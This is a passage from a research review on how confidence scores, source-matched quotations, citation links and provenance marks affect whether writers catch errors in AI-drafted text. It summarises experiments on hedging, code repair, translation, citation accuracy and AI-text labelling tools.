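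A random hedge raised accuracy in one medical experiment, while informative scores failed to do so in another. This may be partly because people have become more sceptical of AI. With no hedge or score, Kim and colleagues' participants correctly answered 33% of the questions that the AI got wrong. In the later experiment, by Villavicencio and colleagues, the figure was 53%, which was already higher than the figure with hedges in the earlier one, so there was less overreliance to remove. Villavicencio and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, having found that many participants expected AI to make mistakes. The explanation is plausible but untested, because their experiment also used different questions, nearly all of their participants had a degree, and every answer had a search panel next to it.

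Small differences in wording can also have large effects. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), 4% of people relied on an answer that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% on one that began "I'm pretty sure it's", and 92% on one that began "I'm quite sure it's". Few writers of English would intend such a large difference between "pretty sure" and "quite sure". A tool that lets the model choose its own hedges could therefore greatly change how much readers rely on an answer, for no good reason.

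The largest benefit came from a shopping task. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues had 120 people use an AI search tool to decide which of two cars had more cargo space for its length. The tool ran on GPT-3, an early large language model. One version coloured a measurement red if the model had given the number a probability of 50% or less. Another version also coloured the remaining measurements green. On a comparison designed to produce a wrong measurement, 26% of people who saw no colours chose the right car, compared with 53% of those who saw only red and 58% of those who saw both colours.

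People reached the correct answer by asking the tool again. Among those whose first query covered the whole comparison, 15 of 31 in the groups with colours asked a meaningful follow-up question, compared with 2 of 19 in the group without. On the previous comparison, where the tool usually gave correct information, only 5 of 24 in the groups with colours did so. The colours therefore caused few needless checks.

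The researchers had made the conditions favourable by supplying the model with correct measurements for everything except the first query of the last task. A red mark therefore usually pointed to a real error, and a second query usually corrected it. In the earlier inequality, the colour raised a person's estimate of p for the right claim, and c was the time it took to type a question.

The tool also coloured only the measurements, whereas the shading in the medical experiment could fall on any word, and some participants called it "visual noise". Token probabilities may also have suited the shopping task. The typical mistake was to give the cargo space with the rear seats up instead of down. If the model split its probability between those two numbers, a red mark would have reflected real uncertainty about the fact.

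### Whether better marks lead to better work

If poor scores explain the disappointing results, better ones should help. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues tested this on code in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023). Thirty programmers each repaired three short AI-written programs, with ten minutes for each. One program had no marks. Another had marks on tokens the model had given a low probability. The third had marks on the tokens programmers were most likely to change, which the researchers identified by having six other people repair the same code first and marking whatever at least four of them edited. Each kind of mark covered about 200 characters across the three programs.

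Marking improbable tokens did not help programmers. The marks often fell on correct code, such as the word that opens a function, just as "The" at the start of a sentence can be improbable without being wrong. Programmers left 73.9% of these tokens unchanged with the marks and 76.8% without them.

Marking the tokens likely to be edited reduced the share that programmers left unchanged from 53.5% to 35.3%. Programmers also worked faster with these marks, averaging 8.6 minutes compared with 9.6 when improbable tokens were marked. Their code passed 50% of the tests, compared with 38% without marks and 30% with marks on improbable tokens, but with only thirty participants these differences in pass rate could be due to chance.

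The display and the amount of marking stayed almost the same, so this is the clearest evidence that the quality of a score affects how people respond. But the better marks were close to an answer key. The equivalent for a writer would be a draft that six fact-checkers had already corrected, and the writer could just use their corrections. Some programmers were also unsure what to do with the marks, since a highlight doesn't show whether to delete a token, change it or add something.

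Professional translators are closer to writers because they revise machine-written prose. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had 24 translators revise machine translations of medical abstracts and social media posts into Italian or Dutch. Some worked without marks. Others saw marks based on the translation model's own uncertainty, on a separate model trained to find errors, or on edits that at least two of three other translators had made to the same text.

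No kind of mark made the translators consistently faster. Two thirds of those who worked with marks were slower on medical abstracts than in a later session without marks, some taking twice as long, but the same proportion were faster on social media posts. Sarti and colleagues found only modest differences between the marks based on human edits and the automatic ones, and they see a gap between the marks' accuracy and their usability. The experiment had three translators for each kind of mark in each language, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect, but it does not support the idea that near-perfect marks would transform revision.

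The medical experiment is another reason to doubt that better scores would be enough. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that overconfident scores may explain why accuracy didn't improve. That could be true of the shaded words, but the bar for the whole answer was a reasonable guide to which answers were wrong. It showed uncertainties of 87%, 75%, 55% and 42% on the four wrong answers, and of 52%, 21% and 7% on three of the right ones. The wrong answer had the higher uncertainty in 11 of the 12 possible pairs of these wrong and right answers. Yet people who saw the bar agreed with 56% of the wrong answers.

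Participants may not have known how to use the number. If "Uncertainty: 87%" means that a "no" answer to a yes-or-no question has an 87% chance of being wrong, then "yes" has an 87% chance of being right. But a reader could also take the label to mean that doctors disagree, or that the AI found little material. Some participants complained that they couldn't tell where the percentages came from.

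### Doubt without a way to settle it

People can see from a score that a claim is doubtful, but they still have to find out whether it is true. In the multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Most lacked the specialist knowledge to improve on the model's answers, so a warning alone would have been little help.

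Villavicencio and colleagues' other explanation for the lack of improvement is that the questions were hard, since they had chosen ones that most people could not answer unaided. Kim and colleagues' earlier medical experiment complicates this explanation. Their group with no AI reported using their own web searches for 93% of the questions. This group got 74.2% right, more than the people who saw the AI's unhedged answers, and took less time. People could evidently answer questions like these without AI, but those who saw the unhedged answers reported doing their own searches for only 19% of the questions.

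Difficulty may therefore matter less than whether people search independently at all. First-person hedges did little to increase searching. Participants who saw them reported searching for 27% of the questions, an increase that could be due to chance. These participants searched more often when an answer had a hedge than when it did not.

None of these experiments varied the effort of checking while keeping the score the same. The shopping task had easy checks and large gains, and the medical task had more demanding checks and no gains, but the two tasks differ in many other ways. The maze experiments varied the effort of checking, but they used explanations instead of scores. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and Zhuang, 2026), a small study of 18 people, found that checking was more efficient when a tool added context and possible responses to its confidence cues.

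### When unmarked text looks safe

Marking part of a text may change how people read the rest. If a tool shades three words in the paragraph about the railway station but leaves the architect's name unmarked, a writer may conclude that the name is correct. One participant in the hedging experiment reasoned this way about whole answers, assuming that when the AI seemed confident it was correct "most of the time".

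The damage depends on how many errors the marks miss. Let s be the share of errors that have a mark, a the share of marked errors that writers catch, and b the share of unmarked errors that they catch. Let k be the share that they would catch with no marks anywhere. Marks reduce the number of surviving errors only if

s × a + (1 − s) × b > k

Suppose writers catch 30% of errors without the tool. With it, they catch 60% of the errors it marks but only 10% of the others, because they have stopped looking for errors in unmarked text. If the tool marks 60% of the errors, writers catch 40% overall. If it marks only 30%, they catch 25%, which is worse than without the tool. With these numbers, the tool has to mark 40% of the errors to break even.

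It isn't clear that b falls below k. The higher agreement with shaded words fits that idea, and Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that word-level cues reassure people. But the experiment didn't compare errors in shaded words with errors in plain ones.

In the code experiment, programmers left 87.1% of the unmarked tokens unchanged when likely edits were marked, and 79.3% of all tokens unchanged when nothing was marked. The second figure should be lower even if the marks had no effect, because it includes the faulty tokens that the marks would have singled out.

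The published averages allow a rough correction. When likely edits were marked, 35.3% of marked tokens, 87.1% of unmarked tokens and 75.3% of all tokens survived, so about 23% of tokens had marks. Without marks, 53.5% of the tokens that would have been marked survived, as did 79.3% of all tokens. If those tokens again made up 23% of the total, about 87% of the rest survived, practically the same as with marks. This estimate ignores small differences in how often each program appeared in each condition, but it gives no sign that marks made programmers trust unmarked code more.

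Vasconcelos and colleagues did see a possible sign of overreliance on the marks in one of the three programs, but they leave the question open. Programmers could pass the tests by deleting a single marked character, but this left a fault that showed up only in an unusual case. Three of the nine programmers who saw the mark on that character submitted the faulty version, as did three of ten with marks on improbable tokens and two of eleven with no marks. These rates are too similar to show anything, though those who saw the mark submitted sooner.

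In the hedging experiment, too, people were no worse at rejecting wrong answers that had no hedge. They got 32.8% of these questions right when other answers had impersonal hedges, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw a hedge, and they did better when other answers had first-person hedges. A direct test would plant errors in unmarked passages and compare how many people catch them with and without marks elsewhere. Until someone runs that test with prose, it is reasonable to worry that people will assume unmarked text is safe, but there is little evidence that they do.

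### From questions and code to drafted prose

Participants in the medical experiments had to say yes or no to one claim at a time, so the task itself drew attention to the claim that might be wrong. Someone revising a paragraph with six claims, though, can improve the style throughout without ever deciding whether the architect's name is right. Kim and colleagues warn that their format doesn't show how hedges would affect a more complex task such as writing an article. Design guidance from Microsoft recommends first-person hedges on the basis of their study, but cautions that measures against overreliance can backfire and need testing with a product's actual users.

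The other experiments gave people a quick way to check. Programmers could run tests, translators had the original text beside the translation, and shoppers could send another query. A writer has none of these for a claim about a fire in 1911, so marks may help less with a factual draft than the evidence on code and translation suggests. Translation is still the nearest comparison, because the translators produced finished prose and had to decide for themselves which sentences to change.

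Errors are also much rarer in drafts than in most of these experiments. Suppose a score flags 70% of wrong claims and 20% of right ones. When half of the claims are wrong, as in the medical experiments, 78% of the flagged claims are wrong. One of the investment memos written by Codex contains about 63 claims, of which 1.8% are wrong on average. The same score would flag about 13 of them, and on average fewer than one of those 13 would be wrong. At five minutes a claim, checking them would take the writer more than an hour.

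## Linking claims and quotations to their sources

A confidence score can help a writer decide which claim to doubt, and a link to the source can make that claim quicker to check. Suppose the paragraph about the railway station came with a link to the archive page that names the architect. A five-minute search might become a 30-second read. With 60 minutes at stake, that check would be worthwhile even if only one claim in a hundred were wrong. The link saves time only if it leads to the right passage and the writer opens it.

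### How a quotation gets its colour

Xu, Zhao and colleagues built Story Assistant, a web tool for people who write stories about climate change (*Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, 2026). When a writer sends a request, the tool retrieves relevant excerpts from its 162 research documents and passes them to the language model gpt-oss-120b, with instructions to answer using word-for-word quotations and numbered citations. The excerpts make the model less likely to invent material, but it can still misquote a document or make up a quotation.

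The software therefore compares each quotation with the source text and scores the match. This score requires only the two texts, unlike one computed from the model's own uncertainty. The software first removes differences in formatting and punctuation, then looks for an exact match, which scores 1.0. If there is none, it looks for a fuzzy match, a large overlap in wording that allows for paraphrase and omissions. A fuzzy match scores between 0.4 and 1.0. If that also fails, the software looks for a keyword match, where the texts share only isolated words. A keyword match requires at least three shared words and scores below 0.4.

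Scores of 0.8 or more produce a green underline, scores from 0.4 to 0.8 a yellow one, and lower scores a red one. Clicking the quotation opens the document at the matching passage.

Suppose a document contains the sentence "The company opened the station in 1874 to serve quarries." Suppose also, as a simplified rule for illustration, that the fuzzy score is the share of the quotation's words that appear in the same order in the source. Four attempts to quote the sentence would then come out as follows:

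| Quotation in the draft | Match | Score | Underline |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The company opened the station in 1874, to serve quarries." | Exact, ignoring the comma | 1.0 | Green |
| "The company opened the station in 1847 to serve quarries." | Fuzzy, 9 of 10 words | 0.9 | Green |
| "The company opened the station in 1874 for local farmers." | Fuzzy, 7 of 10 words | 0.7 | Yellow |
| "Local quarries failed long before any railway company built a station here." | Keywords only | Below 0.4 | Red |

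The second quotation has the wrong year but still gets a green underline, because the mistake changes only one word in ten. The real formula may treat numbers differently, but the thresholds allow some inexact quotations to be underlined in green. A developer could reduce the risk by requiring names and numbers to match exactly.

Green means that a quotation matches its source, not that it is true. If the document has the wrong year, an accurate quotation of the mistake still gets a perfect score, as does a rumour that the document quotes only to reject it. Conversely, a true statement scores badly if it appears in none of the 162 documents, because the system treats anything absent from them as inconsistent. In the user study, one participant described the tool's answers about hydrogen as misleading and factually incorrect, and another complained of outdated sources. The colour also applies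 only to the quotation, not to any conclusion that the model or the writer draws from it.

### How citations fail

Some AI-written citations are to sources that do not exist. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes an early test by Walters and Wilder, who had two models write short literature reviews and checked all 636 references by hand. GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 had invented 18%. Those models are now old, and tools that retrieve documents before answering invent fewer sources.

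More invented references are reaching print. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao and colleagues (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references from 2025 did not exist. Topaz and colleagues found a fabricated reference in about one in 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023 and one in 277 in early 2026, according to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026).

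Expertise in AI does not reliably prevent fabricated citations. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found references to non-existent work in nearly 300 papers from three computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) examines 100 fabricated citations that reviewers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, missed in 2025.

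A quick look may not expose a fabricated reference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, gives an example in which the title and venue belonged to a real paper but the listed authors were prominent scholars in the field, none of whom had written it. A writer who searched for the title would find the paper and might not check the authors. A link isn't a sign that a source is real either. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes an early study in which 18% of fabricated citations had a hyperlink, compared with 5% of real ones.

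Other citations lead to a real source that does not support the claim, so opening the link is not enough to check it. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested the citations in long reports written by 14 models, checking whether each link worked, whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the facts. The models consistently gave working links to relevant pages, but factual support was the weakest of the three measures for every provider. Factual support also got worse when the models searched more, while the other two measures stayed stable.

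Matching quotations to their sources can catch some of these failures with few false alarms. Story Assistant generated 1,340 quotations during the user study, and Xu and colleagues reviewed all 84 that were flagged yellow or red. Of these, 79 were wrong: 37 fabrications, 36 misattributions and 6 paraphrases. The other five were false alarms. This means 94% of the flags were justified, although only 6% of the quotations were flagged. By contrast, the last section's example of a draft with few errors had about 13 flags for fewer than one wrong claim. Software can check directly whether certain words appear in a document, whereas a model's uncertainty is only indirect evidence about a fact.

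Nobody reviewed the 1,256 green quotations, so the share of errors that the colours missed is unknown. The yellow and red underlines would have covered 86% of all errors if 1% of the green quotations were wrong (about 13 unmarked errors), but only 39% if 10% were wrong.

The method also requires a quotation. Most AI-written prose paraphrases its sources, so software has to determine whether two differently worded sentences mean the same thing, which is much harder than comparing words.

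### What writers did with the underlines

Xu and colleagues tested Story Assistant with 26 creative professionals, including journalists, documentary makers and game writers. Each spent 20 minutes developing climate stories with the underlines and 20 without. Both versions gave quotations with numbered badges. Hovering over a badge showed details such as the organisation and year, and clicking it opened the document. In the version without underlines, the quotations were ordinary text.

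The table shows averages per person. The P-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the underlines had no effect. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when its P-value is below 0.05.

| Measure | Plain quotations | Underlined quotations | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the tool (1–7) | 4.58 | 5.11 | 0.036 |
| Ease of verification (1–7) | 5.19 | 5.38 | 0.673 |
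| Information overload (1–7) | 2.15 | 2.88 | 0.066 |
| Source views | 1.77 | 2.58 | 0.256 |
| Time viewing sources | 105 seconds | 192 seconds | 0.177 |
| Source views under 30 seconds | 0.35 | 1.31 | 0.040 |
| Citation hovers | 3.46 | 21.35 | Below 0.001 |

The increase in trust was statistically significant, but the increases in source views and viewing time could be due to chance. The number of people who opened any source rose from 11 to 17. The rise in information overload was just short of significant, and one participant called the quotations "a big wall of text". The paper compares 16 measures, and only the increase in hovers would remain significant after a strict correction for that many tests.

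The increase in brief source views may also be exaggerated, because the logs may not show how long some views in the plain version lasted. In that version, views under 30 seconds and longer views add up to 0.97 per person, but the total is 1.77.

The sixfold rise in hovers came entirely from underlined quotations, which did not respond to the pointer in the plain version, so the two totals are not comparable measures of checking. The averages correspond to about 90 hovers in the plain version, all on badges, and 555 in the underlined version, with 525 on quotations and 30 on badges. Badge hovers therefore fell by two thirds. With the underlines, writers may have looked less often at which organisation had published a document.

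Some hovers on underlines may not have been checks, since a pointer can cross a line while someone reads it. Xu and colleagues report that low-confidence (red) underlines received 3.24 hovers each and high-confidence (green) ones 0.86, and they take this as a sign that the colours directed attention to doubtful quotations. The colours may well have attracted attention, but the comparison overstates how much because it includes only the 18 people who hovered over both kinds. Someone with a single red underline had to hover over it to be included, so their average for red underlines was at least 1. Someone with 20 green underlines needed to hover over only one of them, so their average for green underlines could be as low as 0.05.

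The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure whether participants noticed the fabricated quotations or kept them out of their scripts, so the rise in trust is hard to judge. The rise would be appropriate if writers trusted the green quotations more and the red ones less. But about 94% of the quotations qualified for green, so the colours were mostly reassuring, and one participant said that seeing a score of 100% increased their trust. A tool with so few false alarms could also remove or regenerate failed quotations before the writer sees them, so that writers would not have to notice a colour.

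### Whether sources reduce overreliance

A larger experiment measured which AI answers people accepted. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 US adults answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right on half of them. Theta's answers came with or without an explanation, and with or without three clickable sources. Each participant saw all four combinations twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. Participants could open the sources but were told not to search the web themselves.

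| What came with the answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When answers came without explanations or sources, people agreed with wrong ones more often than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Adding explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Adding only sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, as appropriate reliance requires.

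AI-written prose usually surrounds a claim with supporting detail, so it is closer to the last row of the table. In that row, people accepted 76.9% of wrong answers, almost as many as when they saw a bare answer. Sources offset the harm done by the explanation but did little more.

Most participants in Kim and colleagues' study (189 of 308) never clicked on a source. Participants clicked on sources for 26% of the answers that had them, compared with 64% in the researchers' preliminary study, where 16 people worked on a video call and described their thoughts aloud. Watching people work may therefore exaggerate how much they check.

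When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them. People chose whether to click, so part of the gap may come from more careful people clicking more. Even people who opened a source got most of these questions wrong, although all the sources were real and relevant and most of their information was accurate. People would presumably do worse with fabricated or irrelevant sources.

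Readers could spot some of the AI's mistakes without checking a source. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South America's population lived in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 69.7% of the answers that had contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions arose naturally in three questions, so some of the difference may be due to the questions themselves. Still, software could flag such contradictions in a draft, and the writer could confirm them without leaving the page.

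### Links that reassure without being opened

Even if most people don't open sources, the presence of a link may affect them. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* by attaching irrelevant links to some answers. Their 303 participants asked a chatbot anything they liked and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each group's answers came with zero, one or five links. Some participants got relevant links, while for others the software picked links at random from those for other people's questions.

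In one study, people gave higher trust ratings to answers with links, even when the links were random, though random links raised trust less than relevant ones. Five links raised trust no more than one did.

Hovering over a link revealed its address, but people did this for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had links. Those who looked at a random link rated the answer about the same (7.55) as people rated answers with no links (7.73). Seeing the address may have been enough to remove the reassurance the links gave. The study measured stated trust, so it doesn't show how many false answers people would have put into a document.

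### Free access to the web

In the Theta experiment, people could consult only the sources on the screen, whereas writers can normally search wherever they like. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) let 199 people search freely. Participants answered six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot that answered three correctly and three incorrectly. They could follow the chatbot's links, question it further, press a button that opened a Google search for the question, or use any other site or AI tool. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

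Participants still relied too much on the chatbot, even with web access. Their odds of choosing the right answer were nearly eight times as high when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong, after the researchers adjusted for factors such as trust and the number of pages visited. Every participant had web access, so the experiment can't show how much overreliance it prevented.

People who visited more ordinary web pages were no more accurate. Yazan and colleagues suggest that the chatbot's answer anchored people, and that they stopped once they found one page that agreed with it. Another possible explanation is that the researchers chose questions on which sources conflict. One question was when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. The researchers' answer was 2009, in France, but many pages cite an Estonian law of 2000, the wrong answer that the chatbot gave.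 A writer checking an architect's name in a good archive would find the task easier.

People who consulted other AI tools did better on average, but they were not more accurate on the questions where they used those tools more. The kind of person who seeks a second opinion may therefore do better anyway. People also agreed with the chatbot's wrong answers more often when it opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis than when its tone was neutral.

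Whether participants checked the chatbot's answers depended largely on habit. Eighty-two participants visited ordinary web pages for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere. The accuracy of the chatbot's answer had no detectable effect on whether they looked. All the participants had agreed to install tracking software, which many others refused to do, so the proportions may differ in the wider population.

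Even people who checked the chatbot's answers mostly ignored the links in them. Those links made up only 1% of the ordinary web pages that participants visited. The search button next to the chatbot may have drawn them away. But if writers also prefer to look for evidence themselves, a tool may help them more by making independent searches easier than by adding more links to its own sources. The editor InkSync, for example, suggests search queries.

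## Marking which passages the AI wrote

Software needs a source document to colour a quotation and a model to compute a confidence score. A text editor needs neither to mark AI text, because it only has to track how each piece of text entered the document. The marks show writers which claims they may never have looked into themselves, but not which claims are wrong. If the AI names the wrong architect for a building but gives the correct opening year, both are marked the same way.

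### How an editor records where text came from

An editor that tracks provenance records the text, position and time of every insertion, and whether it was typed, pasted or accepted as an AI suggestion. It then labels the inserted text, called a span, with its origin. If the writer types inside an AI span, the editor splits the span around the new words. If the writer deletes words, the span shrinks.

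Suppose the AI drafts this sentence, with the wrong architect:

"Designed by Edwin Marsh, the station opened in 1874 and soon drew many visitors."

The editor labels all 14 words as AI text. The writer then deletes the last seven words and types seven others:

"Designed by Edwin Marsh, the station opened to carry slate from the local quarries."

The record now contains seven AI words followed by seven human ones. Later the writer deletes the whole sentence and types a new version: "Edwin Marsh designed the station to carry slate from the local quarries." The editor needs a rule to decide what to call each version, and reasonable rules disagree:

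| Rule | Half-rewritten sentence | Fully retyped sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Label each word by who entered it | Seven words AI, seven human | Human |
| Label a sentence AI if any AI word remains | AI | Human |
| Label a sentence AI-influenced if it replaced AI text | AI-influenced | AI-influenced |

The wrong name remains after both rewrites, but two of the three rules remove its mark when the writer retypes the sentence. The third rule keeps the mark, but would also keep it if the writer had replaced every claim with one they had researched. It also leaves an idea unmarked if the writer read it in a chat window and typed it directly into the draft.

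The choice of rule also changes any percentage the editor reports. If the editor counts words, the half-rewritten sentence is 50% AI, but if it counts sentences, the figure is 100%. The Authors Guild, an organisation for American writers, has recommended a limit of 5% AI-generated text without explaining how to measure the percentage.

A provenance record differs from AI detection. A detector estimates from the language patterns in finished text whether a model wrote it, as Grammarly, which makes a popular writing assistant, explains in describing its own record-keeping feature. This works on a document that nobody tracked, but the result is a guess, and a half-rewritten sentence provides mixed evidence. An editor that recorded the 14 words as they arrived can show who entered them. The record can still be misleading, for instance if a writer reads an AI's answer on a phone and types it in.

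### What Grammarly records

Grammarly's Authorship feature works in Microsoft Word and Google Docs. Grammarly announced that it would label text as typed by a human, generated by AI, modified with generative AI, pasted from a known or unknown source, or edited by Grammarly. The software reads the most recent clipboard entry to identify where pasted text came from, according to Chapman University's *Grammarly Authorship is now available to the Chapman community* (2024).

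Plagiarism Today's *Grammarly Updates Authorship, Improves Labeling* (2025) reports that Grammarly used to label text rephrased by its AI as "Typed by a Human". Grammarly later moved this text to "AI-Generated or Rephrased with AI", a category under "Copied from a Source".

Some text has no clear origin under any rule. Plagiarism Today's *How Grammarly Launders AI-Generated Content* (2025) tested Grammarly Authorship on an ordinary article, with the tool turned on from the start. The tool's report attributed 92% of the text to typing, 3% to typing with spelling and grammar corrections, and 2% to a news source the article cited. It listed the remaining 3% as unknown.

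Grammarly presents the finished report as a way to show reviewers how much of a document is original. The report colours each sentence by its source so that the writer can add missing citations. Both uses help with disclosure and credit, but the source categories don't show whether a sentence is true.

### HaLLMark and the shrinking orange text

Research on such marks also began with the disclosure of AI use. In *The Hallmark Effect*, Hoque, Shelton and colleagues (2024) built an early system, HaLLMark, after reviewing what publishers, universities and the US Copyright Office ask writers to report. Its editor has a panel for sending requests to GPT-4. When a writer pastes text from the panel into the document, the software colours it orange to mark it as AI-written and links it to the request that produced it. If the writer rewrites part of the passage, that part loses its colour and counts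 as the writer's own. A pie chart shows the share of text from each origin, and a timeline shows when the writer used the AI.

Writers apply green by hand to mark "AI-influenced" text. In the example, HaLLMark would show the first half of the rewritten sentence in orange. Once the writer had retyped the sentence, it would have no colour unless the writer marked it green. Hoque and colleagues tried to find AI-influenced text automatically, by measuring its overlap with the AI's responses and by using a detector from OpenAI. They dropped both methods because the writing experts on the team found them inconsistent and unreliable.

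Thirteen creative writers used the system for 20 minutes to write a short story. They spent another 20 minutes on a second story, using GPT-4 beside a plain editor. The averages were:

| Measure | Plain editor | HaLLMark |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written share of the story | 13.66% | 3.48% |
| Requests for new text | 5.66 | 6.29 |
| Requests for edits | 2.65 | 2.86 |
| Comfort with publishing under own name (1–7) | 3.39 | 4.92 |
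| Help in telling others about AI use (1–7) | 3.14 | 6.31 |

The writers asked the AI for help about as often with HaLLMark as without it, but much less of the AI's wording stayed in their stories. They may have pasted less or reworded more, and at least one said the colours and the pie chart "encouraged me to modify text generated by the machine". In a factual draft, though, rewording doesn't reliably show care. A writer who wants less orange can rephrase the sentence about Edwin Marsh without finding out who designed the station.

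Hoque and colleagues couldn't have observed this problem because their participants were writing fiction. They chose creative writers partly because invented facts matter less in stories. The higher ratings are evidence that writers felt more comfortable with their stories and better able to explain how they had used AI. The gain in comfort is uncertain because the study had 13 participants.

### Marks for readers

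The marks in *DraftMarks* (Siddiqui, Nasseri and colleagues, 2025) are mainly for people who read the text later, such as teachers. For each piece of text, the software stores whether a person or an AI wrote it, the request that led to it, and the AI's complete original wording. Readers see strips of masking tape over AI text, smudges where the AI changed the tone, and traces of glue where the writer removed an AI passage. The tape can look crumpled where the writer deleted words or torn where the writer added some. Clicking on a mark can bring back the AI's original text.

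DraftMarks treats text that it can match to keystrokes as human and all other text as AI-generated, including anything pasted from another application. A quotation copied from an archive's website would therefore get the wrong label. The software saves a new version of the document when AI text appears, disappears completely, or loses at least ten characters. A factual correction such as changing 1847 to 1874 wouldn't start a new version, because it removes four characters at most.

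Siddiqui and colleagues tested the marks on 70 people who write for work. Everyone read a 600-word essay that someone had written with ChatGPT, then answered seven questions, including some on how the writer had used the AI. Half used DraftMarks, and the other half saw the AI's sentences highlighted, with the chat log alongside. The DraftMarks group averaged 4.29 correct answers and the other group 2.86.

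Both groups could see which sentences came from the AI, so the study compares detailed marking with simple highlighting and can't show what either adds to unmarked text. Readers who saw the simple highlighting rated themselves 5.24 out of 7 on having enough information to assess the writing process, yet got fewer than half of the questions right. Highlighting may make people feel that they understand how a text was written when they don't.

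The researchers suggest, but didn't test, that a reader who sees that a definition came from an AI may look it up. In an earlier round of interviews, some general readers trusted an article less when they saw tape on it, but that is a judgement of the whole text and doesn't locate an error. Academic reviewers mostly saw the marks as extra work.

### Marks that end when the writer accepts

Many writing tools show a suggestion in grey and turn it black once the writer accepts it. The editor in *Who Owns the Text?* (Zhang, Bu and Dhillon, 2026) works this way. When a writer asks for help, it suggests at most one sentence, which the writer can accept up to the next punctuation mark or ignore. Accepted text then looks like the rest of the draft, although the software logs it.

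The 176 participants wrote an email without AI, a project proposal with AI suggestions, and a cover letter with suggestions from "Emma", an AI presented as a writing coach. For half the participants, the software adapted the suggestions to a sample of their earlier writing. On a seven-point scale of how strongly they felt the text was their own, participants scored the proposal about 1.0 point below the email and the cover letter about 0.85 below. They also reported about 0.9 points less effort with AI, on another seven-point scale, and made fewer edits. Roughly 30% of the words in the assisted texts came from accepted suggestions.

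The researchers derive five design patterns from this work. An editor should give suggestions only on request, keep them short, match the writer's style, present any AI persona as a coach and not an author, and make AI text visibly different while the writer decides whether to accept it. Of these, the experiment varied only style matching between otherwise similar groups. Every assisted text used grey suggestions, so the experiment can't show whether the grey made anyone more careful. The type of document also changed with the type of help, and people may feel less attached to a proposal than to an email.

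Style matching raised the ownership score by 0.43 points and the share of AI text in the final draft by about five percentage points. Participants with style matching felt the text was more their own even though it contained more AI wording, so a designer who used ownership as a sign of careful checking would have drawn the wrong conclusion about them.

### Measuring resemblance to AI text

Even without a log, software can compare a draft with what the AI wrote. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026), 47 people read a short story by O. Henry and completed two writing tasks about it, one with an AI suggestion and one without. The AI suggested a full answer for the analytical task and an outline for the creative one. The researchers compared every response with the AI's suggestion for that task, including responses from people who had never seen it.

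| Similarity to the AI's suggestion | Without AI | With AI | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words | 0.093 | 0.108 | 0.050 |
| Structure | 0.025 | 0.042 | 0.029 |
| Positive or negative tone | 0.040 | 0.092 | 0.004 |
| Meaning | 0.642 | 0.676 | 0.086 |

Writing done with AI help was more similar in wording, structure and tone. It was also more similar in meaning, but that increase could be due to chance. Only the result for tone would remain significant after a strict correction for four tests. The differences came mainly from the analytical task, where people saw a full answer rather than an outline. Outlines may leave writers more freedom, but the two tasks also called for different kinds of writing.

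People who had never seen the suggestion still scored 0.642 for similarity to it in meaning, because they were writing about the same story. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a writer took anything from the AI.

Similarity is no better as a guide to errors. The measure of shared words divides the number of distinct words two texts share by the number that appear in either. The half-rewritten sentence about the station shares seven words with the AI's draft, out of 19, and scores 0.37. If another writer changes only the architect's name, from Edwin Marsh to the correct Albert Finch, that sentence scores 11 ÷ 15, or 0.73. The corrected sentence then looks twice as dependent on the AI as the one with the error. The measure also ignores digits, so correcting a year wouldn't change the score.

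Welzel and Vincent built an editor that shows these scores as bars beside the draft and updates them as the writer types. They tried it with four students, who pasted in any AI text they had consulted. One student worked to bring the bars down, while another concluded from them, "I could rely more on it". A trial with four people can only suggest that writers may read the same display differently. The main experiment couldn't test whether writers catch errors either, because the researchers had made sure the AI's suggestions were accurate.

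### Forgetting which ideas came from the AI

Writers might not need marks if they could remember what the AI had contributed. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can, in a preregistered experiment with 184 participants. Each participant came up with five short ideas for each of eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the ocean, then wrote a sentence about each idea. They did half of the ideas and half of the sentences alone, and the rest with a chatbot. When they used the chatbot for ideas, they had to copy its text and could change it only by deleting words.

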